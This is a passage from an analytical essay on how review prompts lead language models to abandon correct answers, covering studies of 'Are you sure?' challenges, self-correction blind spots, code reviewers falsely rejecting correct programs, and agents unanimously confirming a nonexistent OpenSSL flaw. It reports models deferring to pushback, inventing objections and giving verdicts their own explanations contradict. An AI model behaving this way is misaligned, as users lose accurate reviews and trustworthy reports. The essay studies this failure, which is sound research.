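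The first remedy tests the effect of position by repeating the original question after the review prompt, so that the question comes last in the input. The second remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. Qingjie Zhang and colleagues took a few cases in which a model had wrongly changed a correct answer, rewrote the second reply so that it kept the answer, and trained the model on those. They used ten examples for the GPT models and four for Llama, at a cost of less than a cent.

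The table shows the effect on the harm and recovery rates, in per cent, when the challenge was "Are you sure?" The paper gives the harm rates, and it gives the recovery rates without a remedy. The recovery rates with a remedy can be calculated from its accuracy figures.

| Model | Remedy | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 11.3 | 29.0 |
| | Question repeated | 6.0 | about 29 |
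| | Fine-tuned | 0 | 23 to 25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 34.0 | 52.3 |
| | Question repeated | 23.1 | about 39 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0 | about 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.8 | 67.7 |
| | Question repeated | 52.8 | about 64 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0 | about 2 |

Repeating the question almost halved GPT-4o's harm rate but did not change its recovery rate, so the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-3.5 changed fewer of both its right and its wrong answers, and its sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.47. The effect also depends on how the user challenges the answer. When the user suggested the opposite answer, repeating the question raised GPT-3.5's harm rate from 26.4% to 36.7%.

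Fine-tuning reduced the harm rates to zero, but it also stopped GPT-3.5 and Llama from correcting their mistakes, so the harm rates alone don't show that it is the better remedy. Every training example showed a model keeping its answer, and these two models seem to have learned to do that whether the answer was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they raised their criterion for objecting to an answer so far that they almost never did. GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers.

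A model can also lose a correct result on a longer task, because revising the answer means doing the whole task again. In one example, a model controlling a simulated household robot successfully put two pillows on a sofa. In its review, it wrote that it had completed the task and should use the same method again. On the second attempt, it put the first pillow on the sofa, then tried to pick up the second from an armchair without walking back to it, and failed. Since the review found no fault, neither presupposition nor pushback is needed to explain the loss. Strict marking also creates some losses. On a question about a brewery, the group counted a revision from "Stone Brewing" to "Stone Brewing Co." as a failure.

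### Whose text is under review

In most review experiments, the model's answer stays in the model's own part of the conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether that placement matters. He took problems with an error in the answer or the working and presented each in two versions, with the error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The versions were otherwise identical, and neither included a review prompt. When the user's message asked what 1 + 1 is and then said "the answer is 3", the model explained that the answer is 2. When the same words appeared in its own reply, it stopped without adding anything.

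The benchmark has 2,047 problems, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

**1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)**

A model that recovers equally well in both cases scores 0%, and one that never recovers from an error in its own reply scores 100%. The average over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%, meaning they reached the correct answer roughly a third as often when the error was in their own reply as in the other case. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

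The models therefore had the knowledge to fix these errors but did not use it. The size of the effect is specific to this set-up, however, because Tsui planted the errors. When mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about correct answers, because every problem in the three data sets contains an error. The blind spot could arise because models check a user's text more carefully than their own or because they object to it more readily, and only tests on correct answers could distinguish these explanations. If models object more readily to a user's text, copying an answer into the review prompt would make them more likely to change a correct one. Fengyuan Liu and colleagues copied the answer into the prompt, whereas Dancheng Liu and colleagues left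 it in the conversation. Their experiments may therefore differ in whose text the model appeared to be reviewing, as well as in wording.

Tsui also traced the effect of placement to activity inside the model that researchers can manipulate. He computed the average difference in internal activity between the two versions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then shifted the models' activity towards the user-message state while they processed errors in their own replies. They generally corrected more of the errors as the shift grew, while random shifts of the same size mostly had no effect. When the shift was too large, Llama did worse on the simplest problems and occasionally began a new reply, as if its own text had been a message from someone else.

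A much simpler intervention, adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" suggests reconsidering without presupposing an error. It barely moved the models' activity in the direction Tsui had identified, so models can arrive at a correction in at least two ways. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many such words, had little or no blind spot. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

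### Messages that assume an error and do no harm

One experiment found almost no harm from messages marking a step as wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, solve word problems that needed only addition. They trained a detector on the model's internal states to flag sums that were probably wrong. After each flagged sum, they added a short message to the model's output and repeated the sum up to the equals sign. The model then filled in the result again.

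The detector flagged 178 sums that really were wrong and 22 that were right. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Label in the paper | Message begins | Wrong sums corrected, of 178 | Right sums kept, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | "That step looks suspicious." | 21 | 22 |
| Neutral | "That step looks incorrect." | 21 | 22 |
| Specific | "The calculation in this step is incorrect." | 18 | 22 |
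| Stronger | "That's definitely wrong." | 16 | 21 |
| Detailed | "I made an error in adding these numbers." | 11 | 22 |

With both the "suspicious" and "neutral" messages, the model corrected 11.8% of the wrong sums and kept all of the right ones. The "neutral" message says that the step looks incorrect, and if anything suggests an error more strongly than the "suspicious" one, so the result does not show that a neutral prompt has the same effect as one that assumes an error. Sun and colleagues tested no message that left open whether the step was correct, and did not report what happened if the model redid the sum with no message.

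Across the five messages in the table that cast doubt on a sum or called it wrong, the model changed one right sum to a wrong one. The sample is small, so a message that spoiled none of the 22 right sums could still have a true harm rate as high as about 13%. But the detector had flagged these sums as doubtful, so they should have been easier to change than most. The task probably made such changes less likely, because the model only had to add two numbers again and could not raise a plausible but irrelevant objection, as GPT-3.5 did about where snakes live. Firmer accusations also corrected fewer errors, though they should have corrected more if they had prompted a more careful check.

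The message also appeared in the model's own output, so no user was disagreeing with it. This may have helped the model keep its correct sums too, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the task.

### Crossing the speaker with the presupposition

Separating them would take an experiment that varies who speaks independently of what the words take for granted. It would start with a fixed set of a model's own first answers, some right and some wrong, and use four review texts:

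| Speaker | Error presupposed | Matter left open |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "Find the errors in the answer above." | "Check whether the answer above contains errors." |
| Start of the model's reply | "Let me find the errors in the answer above." | "Let me check whether the answer above contains errors." |

The request for a final answer would be the same in all four cases and would not mention problems or improvement. A fifth condition, in which the model simply answers the question again, would show how many answers change without any review. Running each condition several times would help estimate the noise.

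If the presupposition does the damage, the texts on the left should have higher harm rates than those on the right, whoever speaks. If the models are giving way to a user, both texts in the user's message should do more harm than their counterparts in the model's reply. The two causes might also reinforce each other, so that presupposing an error does more harm when it comes from a user. The measure of that is a difference between differences in the harm rate h:

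**(h for user, presupposed − h for user, open) − (h for model, presupposed − h for model, open)**

A positive value would mean that presupposing an error changes answers partly because the model defers to the user. The experiment would also need the recovery rates to show whether a text changed the model's sensitivity or only its criterion.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Qingjie Zhang and colleagues varied the challenge but always put it in the user's message. Sun and colleagues varied the message but always put it in the model's output. Tsui varied where the error appeared but didn't use a review prompt. The experiment would have to rely mainly on open-weight models because, as Tsui notes, experimenters can't write the start of most closed models' replies.

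## Fault-finding in code, proofs and open-ended work

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with one short right answer. People also ask models to review programs, proofs, essays and plans, where a reviewer can nearly always find something to criticize. The harm these criticisms do depends partly on whether anyone, including the model, can check them.

### Checkable and uncheckable faults

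A *checkable fault* is one that a reviewer can confirm or rule out by a procedure that gives the same result whoever carries it out. Examples include an arithmetic error, a broken rule in a puzzle, and a failed program test. An *uncheckable fault* is one that no such procedure can settle, such as a dull style, a weak clue in a word game, or a disputed reading of the question.

The difference matters because a claim about a checkable fault can be shown to be false. If a model objects that a list of words is out of alphabetical order, anyone can read the list and see whether it is. If it objects that a paragraph lacks energy, no one can prove it wrong, and the same complaint can be made about the rewritten paragraph. So if asking models for problems leads them to supply some, the effect should be strongest where the faults can't be checked.

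Whether a fault can be checked also depends on what the reviewer can do. A programmer can run a program and see in seconds whether it crashes on an empty list. A model that has only the text must trace the program step by step and may make a mistake. Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but a reader of a proof in ordinary prose can always say that a step needs more justification, and mathematicians differ over how much is enough.

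### Logic puzzles, exams and word games

Stav and colleagues tested tasks at both ends of this range. On the satisfiability puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check, models changed right answers to wrong ones after review in at most 2.1% of all cases. This rate reached 13.25% on BBEH and 9.3% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

The published figures are shares of all questions, so the table converts them to harm rates, in per cent. The Gemini Pro row is for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the last.

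| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.1 | 35.1 | 63.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 37.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 23.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 0 | 3.5 | 27.3 |

The rates for Humanity's Last Exam overstate the harm done by review. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 of 200 questions right at first, a score that guessing could produce, so many of those answers were probably lucky. During review, the model changed 17 of the 22 correct answers to wrong ones but corrected 22 wrong answers, so accuracy rose slightly.

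The review prompts also differed between tasks. For satisfiability, the prompt told the model to go through the clauses and gave it a phrase to write if the solution was correct. For BBEH, it told the model to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to write "No errors found" if the reasoning was sound. For Humanity's Last Exam, it told the model to identify any flaws and provide only a critique, with no set reply for a flawless solution. The harm rates rise as the faults become harder to check, but also as the prompts become more one-sided. Stav and colleagues didn't test any task with another task's prompt, so their results can't separate the two causes.

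Results within BBEH support the idea that review helps more when answers are easier to check. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each of the benchmark's 23 kinds of question. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain in accuracy from review. Movie recommendations, which the two models rated among the hardest to verify, lost 4.3 points, while sorting words gained 7.9. The pattern is loose, since logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a middling rating. The correlation is also with net gains, not harm rates.

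Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved very differently on a task with no single right answer. In a version of the word game Codenames, the model saw six words, three of them targets, and had to give a one-word clue that would lead another player to the targets and away from the decoys. A review prompt then asked whether the clue did this, and told the model to accept it if it was good and override it if it was "risky or weak". Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues. Almost any single word that has to suggest three others is risky or weak in some way, so the model could find a reason to object to nearly every clue.

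The other four models replaced between 38.4% and 85.0% of their clues, and their scores rose. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which replaced 85.0%, gained about a tenth of a point per game out of a possible three, while Haiku lost about the same amount. Frequent replacement suggests that a model objects indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that the new clues were worse.

Haiku objected much less often in two other word games, Wordle and Hangman. The review prompts for both games presented the model's own guess as another player's suggestion and asked whether it could think of a better one. Haiku replaced 30.3% of its guesses in Wordle and 2.1% in Hangman, a more than tenfold difference between tasks with nearly the same prompt.

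### Correct programs that fail review

Programs are a middle case because anyone who can run them can check them for faults, but the reviewing model often can't run them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used about 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with a correct program and a buggy one for each task. The models reviewed the benchmarks' programs rather than their own, so the results below are false rejections, not changed answers.

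They used three prompts:

- **Verdict only** asked for a yes or no.
- **Verdict and reason** asked for a yes or no and then a short explanation of why the program did or did not meet the requirement.
- **Verdict, reason and repair** asked for a yes or no, and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected under the three prompts, in that order.

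| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

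Even with the shortest prompt, the models rejected between a quarter and three quarters of the correct programs. Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts lead to more wrong rejections. The prompt that also asks for a repair did have a higher rate than the shortest prompt in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But their conclusion does not hold for asking for a reason alone, which raised the rate in eight combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one.

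Gemini's increases may be noise. Jin and Chen published a second set of results for the longest prompt, apparently from a separate run, in which Gemini rejected 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% of the correct programs on the three benchmarks, all below its rates under the shortest prompt. In this second set, the other four models still rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest, although Claude's rate on HumanEval was 46.0%, up from 36.0% in the first set.

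The models caught a few more bugs under the longer prompts. GPT-4o accepted 19 of the buggy programs in MBPP under the shortest prompt and almost none under the longest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, out of about 513. It rejected at least 14 more correct programs for each extra bug it caught. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved much more than the sensitivity, at least for Gemini on HumanEval, where d′ works out at 2.0 under both the shortest and the longest prompt.

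The three prompts, which Jin and Chen tested on the same programs, differ in how much they ask for, and none presupposes an error. The longest asks whether the code satisfies the requirement and treats a fault as only a possibility ("If your answer was NO"). But it gives further instructions only for a no, whereas the middle prompt asks for a reason either way. This may explain why the longest prompt raised rejections so consistently when the middle one did not. Its request for a repair is an equally good explanation, and Jin and Chen didn't test a prompt that asked for reasons only after a no, without requesting a repair.

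Both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. If the models kept to that order, their extra rejections came from reading the prompt, not from writing down an objection and then treating it as established, which is what happened in the snake transcript.

### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted the stated reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections into categories. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would make it fail. Another 14.1% were complaints that the program missed a requirement the task didn't contain, 13.2% were claims of a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% were misreadings of the requirement. Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare.

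This counts against the prediction that models overcorrect mainly where faults can't be checked. The models claimed, for example, that a loop in a correct program stopped one step early. Running the program would have refuted such a claim, but the models couldn't run anything. Being able to check a claim in principle doesn't protect a correct program if the reviewer doesn't check it.

Sometimes the stated reason didn't support the rejection. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' verdicts with their explanations, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions among its own replies, and in 93% of them it had rejected the program but given an explanation that read as approval. Gemini tended to do the opposite, accepting the program while describing a defect in 88% of its 147 contradictions.

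Even when models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations named the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. They described the symptom correctly more than 90% of the time, but that is easier, since "gives the wrong output" describes most bugs. In one case, a program that should have counted the digits of a number stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted the program's faulty output, but described the bug as missing logic rather than a wrong value. A model that rejects most programs will reject most buggy ones too, so a high catch rate is weak evidence that it found the bugs.

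### Running the program

Jin and Chen then added a check that the models couldn't make themselves. When a model rejected a program and offered a repaired version, software ran both on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. If the original passed and the repair either behaved the same way or failed, the software reversed the rejection. If the original failed and the repair passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the software fell back on the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice.

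Averaged over the five models, the rate of wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs that the models accepted rose by at most two percentage points on each benchmark.

The filter would probably help less in ordinary work than this improvement suggests. The benchmarks' tests largely define which programs count as correct, so the filter had something close to the answer key that Kim, Baldi and McAleer used to decide when to stop revising. A project with tests that good could run them before asking a model to review the code. Still, the result shows that many of the rejections rested on claims that running the program would have refuted.

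### A flaw that didn't exist

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) reports a case in which many reviewers agreed on a checkable fault before anyone checked it. Agarwal was using language-model agents to look for security flaws in widely used software, including the encryption library OpenSSL. The agents reported that OpenSSL was vulnerable to a padding-oracle attack, in which an attacker sends many altered copies of an encrypted message and watches how the software responds to each. If it responds differently when the decrypted text has the expected filler, or padding, the attacker can gradually recover the message.

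The agents had assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the message's true key. This holds for the original message, but an altered copy that happens to have valid padding yields a wrong key, which then fails OpenSSL's next check. An attacker can't distinguish that failure from invalid padding, and so learns nothing. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, built OpenSSL and ran three cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which refuted the supposed flaw.

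Agarwal writes in several places that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw. In his fuller account, the whole OpenSSL campaign had roughly 80 agents, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed the flaw. In either case, the agents' agreement adds little evidence because they shared the same mistaken assumption and so weren't independent.

The compliance account explains only part of this case. The first agents were looking for flaws and reported one that wasn't there, as the account predicts. But Agarwal says that reviewers told to attack the claim also endorsed it, and a reviewer that simply complied with the prompt would have rejected it. The shared assumption apparently influenced the reviewers more than the instruction did.

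Agarwal responded by requiring a test before reporting any flaw, and by explicitly ordering some agents to disprove each candidate. Across seven targets, the agents eliminated about 135 of 171 candidates. These reviewers' prompt also favoured one outcome, and Agarwal didn't measure how many of the eliminated flaws were real, though at least one was. Reviewers unanimously dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to search for other ways to trigger it, found one that needed 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

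This is a field report by one person who changed his methods as he went along. He didn't compare different wordings or remove parts of the procedure to see what each contributed. The two cases show that unanimous reviewers can be wrong in both directions, but not how much the prompts contributed to their errors.

### Correct solutions presented as wrong

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested a prompt that presupposes an error in worked solutions to mathematical and logical puzzles. The prompt gave the model a problem and two solutions, headed "your solution" and "correct solution", and asked it to compare them and "identify the errors in your solution". In the ordinary version, "your solution" was a flawed one from OpenAI's o3 and "correct solution" was a correct one from a human. The group then swapped them, so that the correct human solution was labelled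 as the model's own and o3's flawed one as correct.

More than 60% of the time, the models agreed that the human solution was wrong and explained its supposed error. They very rarely insisted it was right. When the solutions were in their proper places, nearly all the models admitted the error, and three of the six then corrected it in over 80% of cases. The sample is small because o3 had failed on only 14 of the 50 hard problems the group examined.

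The wording was the same in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show what the presupposition contributed. The prompt also labeled another solution as correct and the human's work as the model's own. A reviewer who trusts the person asking has good reason to believe such labels, which may explain some of the false admissions. Testing the effect of the wording would require a third version that kept the labels but asked only whether "your solution" contained errors.

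One of the puzzles asks for a way to make 5 from two 2s and any mathematical symbols. The human solution raises .2 to the power −2, which gives 25, and takes the square root. o3's solution writes the 2s side by side as 22, takes the square root, which is about 4.69, and rounds up. When the human solution was presented as DeepSeek's chat model's own, the model objected that ".2" could count as three symbols, with an implied zero before the point. When o3's solution was presented as its own, the same model objected that writing 22 used more than two 2s.

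Both solutions do give 5 from two 2s, so it is debatable whether o3's was flawed at all. The model did not dispute the arithmetic, which could be checked. Its two objections were about the puzzle's rules, which calculation cannot settle, and each was to the solution presented as wrong in the prompt.

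## Whether a review prompt can be neutral

A neutral prompt is the obvious remedy for one that leads a model to find errors that aren't there, but researchers use "neutral" in different ways. Some mean that the wording doesn't mention an error, and others that it mentions both possible verdicts. One could also call a prompt neutral if it leads a model to spoil correct answers as often as it repairs wrong ones. Many published prompts meet one of these standards and fail another.

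### Naming no error

A review prompt can imply an error without mentioning one. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), each model gave 60 judgments on practical cases and then received the prompt "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The paper describes this prompt as specifying no direction of conclusion, but a request to reconsider from one particular perspective suggests that the first answer neglected it. This was mostly true, since 49 to 56 of each model's 60 first answers had scored low on causal reasoning. Each model had only 4 to 11 better answers, so the experiment could show very little about whether the same prompt makes good answers worse.

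"Neutral" can also mean free of emotional cues. *HEART* (2025), a study of emotional feedback, uses "affect-neutral" in this sense for the prompts it compares with its emotional ones. One reads only "Reflect on your response." Another calls for a review for "any errors or inconsistencies" and adds "If you find any, correct them". The "if" keeps this prompt from presupposing an error, but it mentions only faults and gives an instruction only for the case where the model finds one. It therefore points towards a fault more strongly than the first, although both are affect-neutral.

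Dancheng Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for neutral wording. They define a fair prompt as one that does not influence the model, directly or indirectly, to change or keep its answer, and advise researchers to avoid both negative and positive phrases. They say their "verify whether" prompt, which asks the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question", is completely unbiased.

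That prompt presupposes nothing about correctness, but it arguably favours the existing answer. "Verify" often means "confirm" in everyday use. "Most appropriate" is a positive phrase, which they themselves advise against, and the prompt mentions only the possibility that the existing answer is the best one. Few people would call a prompt unbiased if it asked the model to verify whether another answer would be more appropriate, though it would raise the same question.

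The results can't show whether the "verify whether" prompt is fair. After that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo changed none of its 162 correct answers on CommonSenseQA and 9 of its 38 wrong ones. A fair prompt would produce that pattern if the model were good at judging its answers, but so would a prompt that favored keeping answers. The theory from Dancheng Liu and colleagues can't distinguish the two cases either, because it assumes for simplicity that a model changes no answers under a fair prompt. Under that assumption, a prompt that discouraged every change would look perfectly fair.

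### Naming both verdicts

An alternative is to mention both possibilities, so that neither stands out. Dancheng Liu and colleagues argue that the words "correct" and "incorrect" can influence a model even when a prompt contains both, so they removed both from their "verify whether" prompt.

Their "Is it correct?" prompt is a poor test of the argument, because it asks the model to locate the faulty logic if the answer is incorrect and asks for nothing if it is correct. The results also differ by model and task. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed 57 right answers to wrong ones after "Is it correct?" and 11 after "verify whether". The corresponding counts were one and three for Mistral-7B, and one and none for GPT-4-Turbo. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept all its right answers with both prompts, and it corrected seven wrong ones after "Is it correct?" and four after "verify whether". The largest losses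 came on the sports task, where "Is it correct?" cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 83% to 68% and GPT-4-Turbo's from 91% to 79%, while "verify whether" lowered neither model's accuracy. The request to locate faulty logic, rather than the naming of both verdicts, could have caused these losses too.

Zhang used a different prompt for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. It asks the model to verify its previous answer step by step, keep it if it is correct, and correct it if it is wrong. This removes the lopsidedness of "Is it correct?" by giving an instruction for each verdict.

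In one such run, Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly. On review, it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and made 31 of its right ones wrong. Although it was far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, it lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. However, about half of the model's first attempts and 546 of its reviews hit a length limit before the reasoning had finished, so some of these changes may come from unfinished work.

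### Mixing prompts that lean opposite ways

If every prompt leans, two prompts that lean in opposite directions might cancel out. Fengyuan Liu and colleagues tried this with a method they call Mixture of Prompts. They write p↑ for a prompt that makes a model object too often and p↓ for one that makes it object too rarely. For p↑ they used "check if the answer is wrong", and for p↓ "verify if the answer is correct". The aim is to find

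**final answer = the answer with the highest P(answer | first answer, p↑, p↓)**

This is the most probable answer given the first answer and both prompts. They approximated it in different ways:

- **Vote.** The model writes several reviews under each prompt, and the most common final answer wins. In a tie, the first answer stands.
- **Single balanced prompt.** One prompt describes an agent that can "verify the correctness of, or identify mistakes in" answers, and asks it to check "if the answer is wrong or correct".
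- **Prompt array.** The model writes one review, but both prompts influence every word of it.

The prompt array chooses each word by multiplying two probabilities:

**next word = the word W with the highest P(W | p↑, words so far) × P(W | p↓, words so far)**

Multiplying the probabilities favours words that both prompts make reasonably likely. A word with a probability of 0.9 under one prompt and 0.05 under the other scores 0.045, which is lower than the 0.09 for a word with a probability of 0.3 under both.

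The table gives the results for Llama-3 8B, in per cent.

| Benchmark | First answer | Version | Accuracy after review | Harm rate | Wrong answers left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.1 | Vote | 65.1 | 0.9 | 94.9 |
| | | Balanced prompt | 65.2 | 1.2 | 91.7 |
| | | Prompt array | 61.5 | 5.3 | 94.9 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | Vote | 82.3 | 1.9 | 93.5 |
| | | Balanced prompt | 81.3 | 3.1 | 90.5 |
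| | | Prompt array | 66.6 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 76.1 | Vote | 76.5 | 0.8 | 94.1 |
| | | Balanced prompt | 76.3 | 0.6 | 95.9 |
| | | Prompt array | 75.4 | 1.1 | 97.0 |

The vote and the balanced prompt kept the harm rate near 1% on MMLU and CommonSenseQA and at 2% to 3% on GSM8K, compared with 13% to 25% for the request to check if the answer was wrong. However, both methods left more than 90% of the wrong answers unchanged on every benchmark, so the review accomplished almost nothing. The largest gain, 1.1 points on MMLU, is 11 questions out of 1,000.

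The balanced prompt combined the other two and gave both verdicts equal space, but the model did not weigh them equally. On MMLU, the model's criterion, c, works out at 1.8 with the balanced prompt, compared with 0.6 for "check if wrong" and 2.3 for "verify if correct". On the other two benchmarks, the criterion with the balanced prompt was also much closer to that with "verify if correct".

The vote favours the first answer. If half of the votes come from the "verify" prompt and all of these support the first answer, no alternative can win, because a tie preserves the first answer. The answer can change only if some of the "verify" reviews also abandon it, which they rarely do.

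The prompt array was the least successful version. On MMLU, the model objected to 5.3% of its right answers and 5.1% of its wrong ones, so its objections did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the harm rate was close to that of the fault-finding prompt alone. One possible reason is that choosing each word to suit two prompts at once disrupts the reasoning, but Fengyuan Liu and colleagues did not test this.

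### Five instructions for the same answers

In Zhang's BoolQ experiment, the most recent controlled comparison of review wordings, 11 open-weight models reviewed the same first answers under five instructions, and average accuracy fell under all of them. The instructions formed a scale:

| Instruction | What it encouraged |
|---|---|
| Hard-stay and stay | Keep the answer unless there is an explicit or direct contradiction |
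| Neutral | Check for consistency, and change only if the passage clearly contradicts the answer |
| Switch and hard-switch | Move away from the answer if the reasoning has any plausible weakness |

The neutral instruction did the least damage, and stronger pushes to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones.

The "neutral" instruction leans toward keeping the answer. Zhang's default version tells the model to double-check its reasoning and adds "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." That sets a condition for changing the answer and none for keeping it. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt leaning mildly toward keeping the answer did better than stronger pushes in either direction, not that a prompt without any lean does the least harm.

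Oddly, the two "stay" instructions reduced accuracy more than the neutral one. A model that keeps every answer loses no accuracy, so stronger encouragement to keep answers should bring the loss closer to zero. Perhaps the "stay" instructions prevented more helpful flips than harmful ones, or perhaps the differences are noise. Zhang presents the averages only in a chart without uncertainty intervals, so the ranking of the least harmful instructions is uncertain. The chart also shows flips as shares of all questions, so readers can't compare harm and recovery rates without knowing the 11 models' initial accuracy.

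Zhang also measured how much probability one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to the correct answer before and after review. Review often lowered this probability, as well as changing some of the model's replies.

### Permission to change nothing

Another approach is to make "no change" an explicitly allowed reply. A model that finds nothing wrong can then give that reply instead of refusing the task.

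For arithmetic, Zhang used a prompt that told the model to "Act as a verifier, not a fresh solver" and to treat its previous answer as the default. The model had to reply KEEP with the old answer, or CHANGE with a corrected one if it could identify a concrete contradiction. A program then applied the decision.

OLMo-3-7B changed nothing under this prompt. It had the same 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right before and after the review, and corrected none of its 786 wrong answers. The model explicitly replied KEEP 869 times. The program recorded another 432 replies, a third of the kept answers, as KEEP by default, apparently because they contained no usable decision. The run also limited each reply to 256 tokens (word fragments), which may have left little room for checking.

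The procedure had a harm rate of zero, but its recovery rate was also zero. Like the fine-tuning that taught models never to change an answer, it kept wrong answers as well as correct ones.

The option to keep an answer doesn't always have this effect. With the same type of prompt, Llama-3.1-8B replied CHANGE on 731 problems, more than half, and its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.0%. Qwen2.5-32B gave 586 KEEP replies and 69 CHANGE replies, but the program counted 664 failed changes, so half of its reviews were unusable. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A small change in accuracy can therefore mean that the model approved its answers, or that it could not follow the reply format.

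*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave models the option to stop refining their answers. Its 1,000 problems include mathematics and essays on law and the humanities, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, which GPT-4.1 used to grade the answers. After each answer, the prompt told the model to reply with a fixed stop word if it thought there was "absolutely nothing left to refine", and otherwise to continue refining.

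That option makes stopping much harder to justify than continuing. A writer can always find something to refine in an essay, so a model that followed the wording literally would almost never stop. In practice, the models stopped after three to four turns on average, out of a maximum of five. Proprietary reasoning models tended to stop earlier than open ones.

The table shows the share of problems on which an answer met every criterion, in per cent.

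| Model | First answer | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

None of these models' scores changed by more than about two points, although each had plenty of room to improve. Some larger losses don't show up in the strict score. The share of individual criteria that DeepSeek-R1 met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%, mostly between the second and third turns. In one third-turn transcript, the model wrote that "no substantive refinements are needed". If it sometimes sent a short confirmation instead of its full answer, the grader would have marked the missing content as a failure, which might explain part of the drop.

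Lee and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the checklist in the prompt and the stop option unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% at the fifth turn, up from 31.3%, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%, up from 4.6%. Both models could revise well when the prompt specified what to revise. The comparison overstates their ability, since the checklists came largely from reference answers and so gave away part of the solution. Still, it suggests that neutral wording can't show a model where the real faults are, though it can remove a reason to invent faults.

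### Equal harm and recovery

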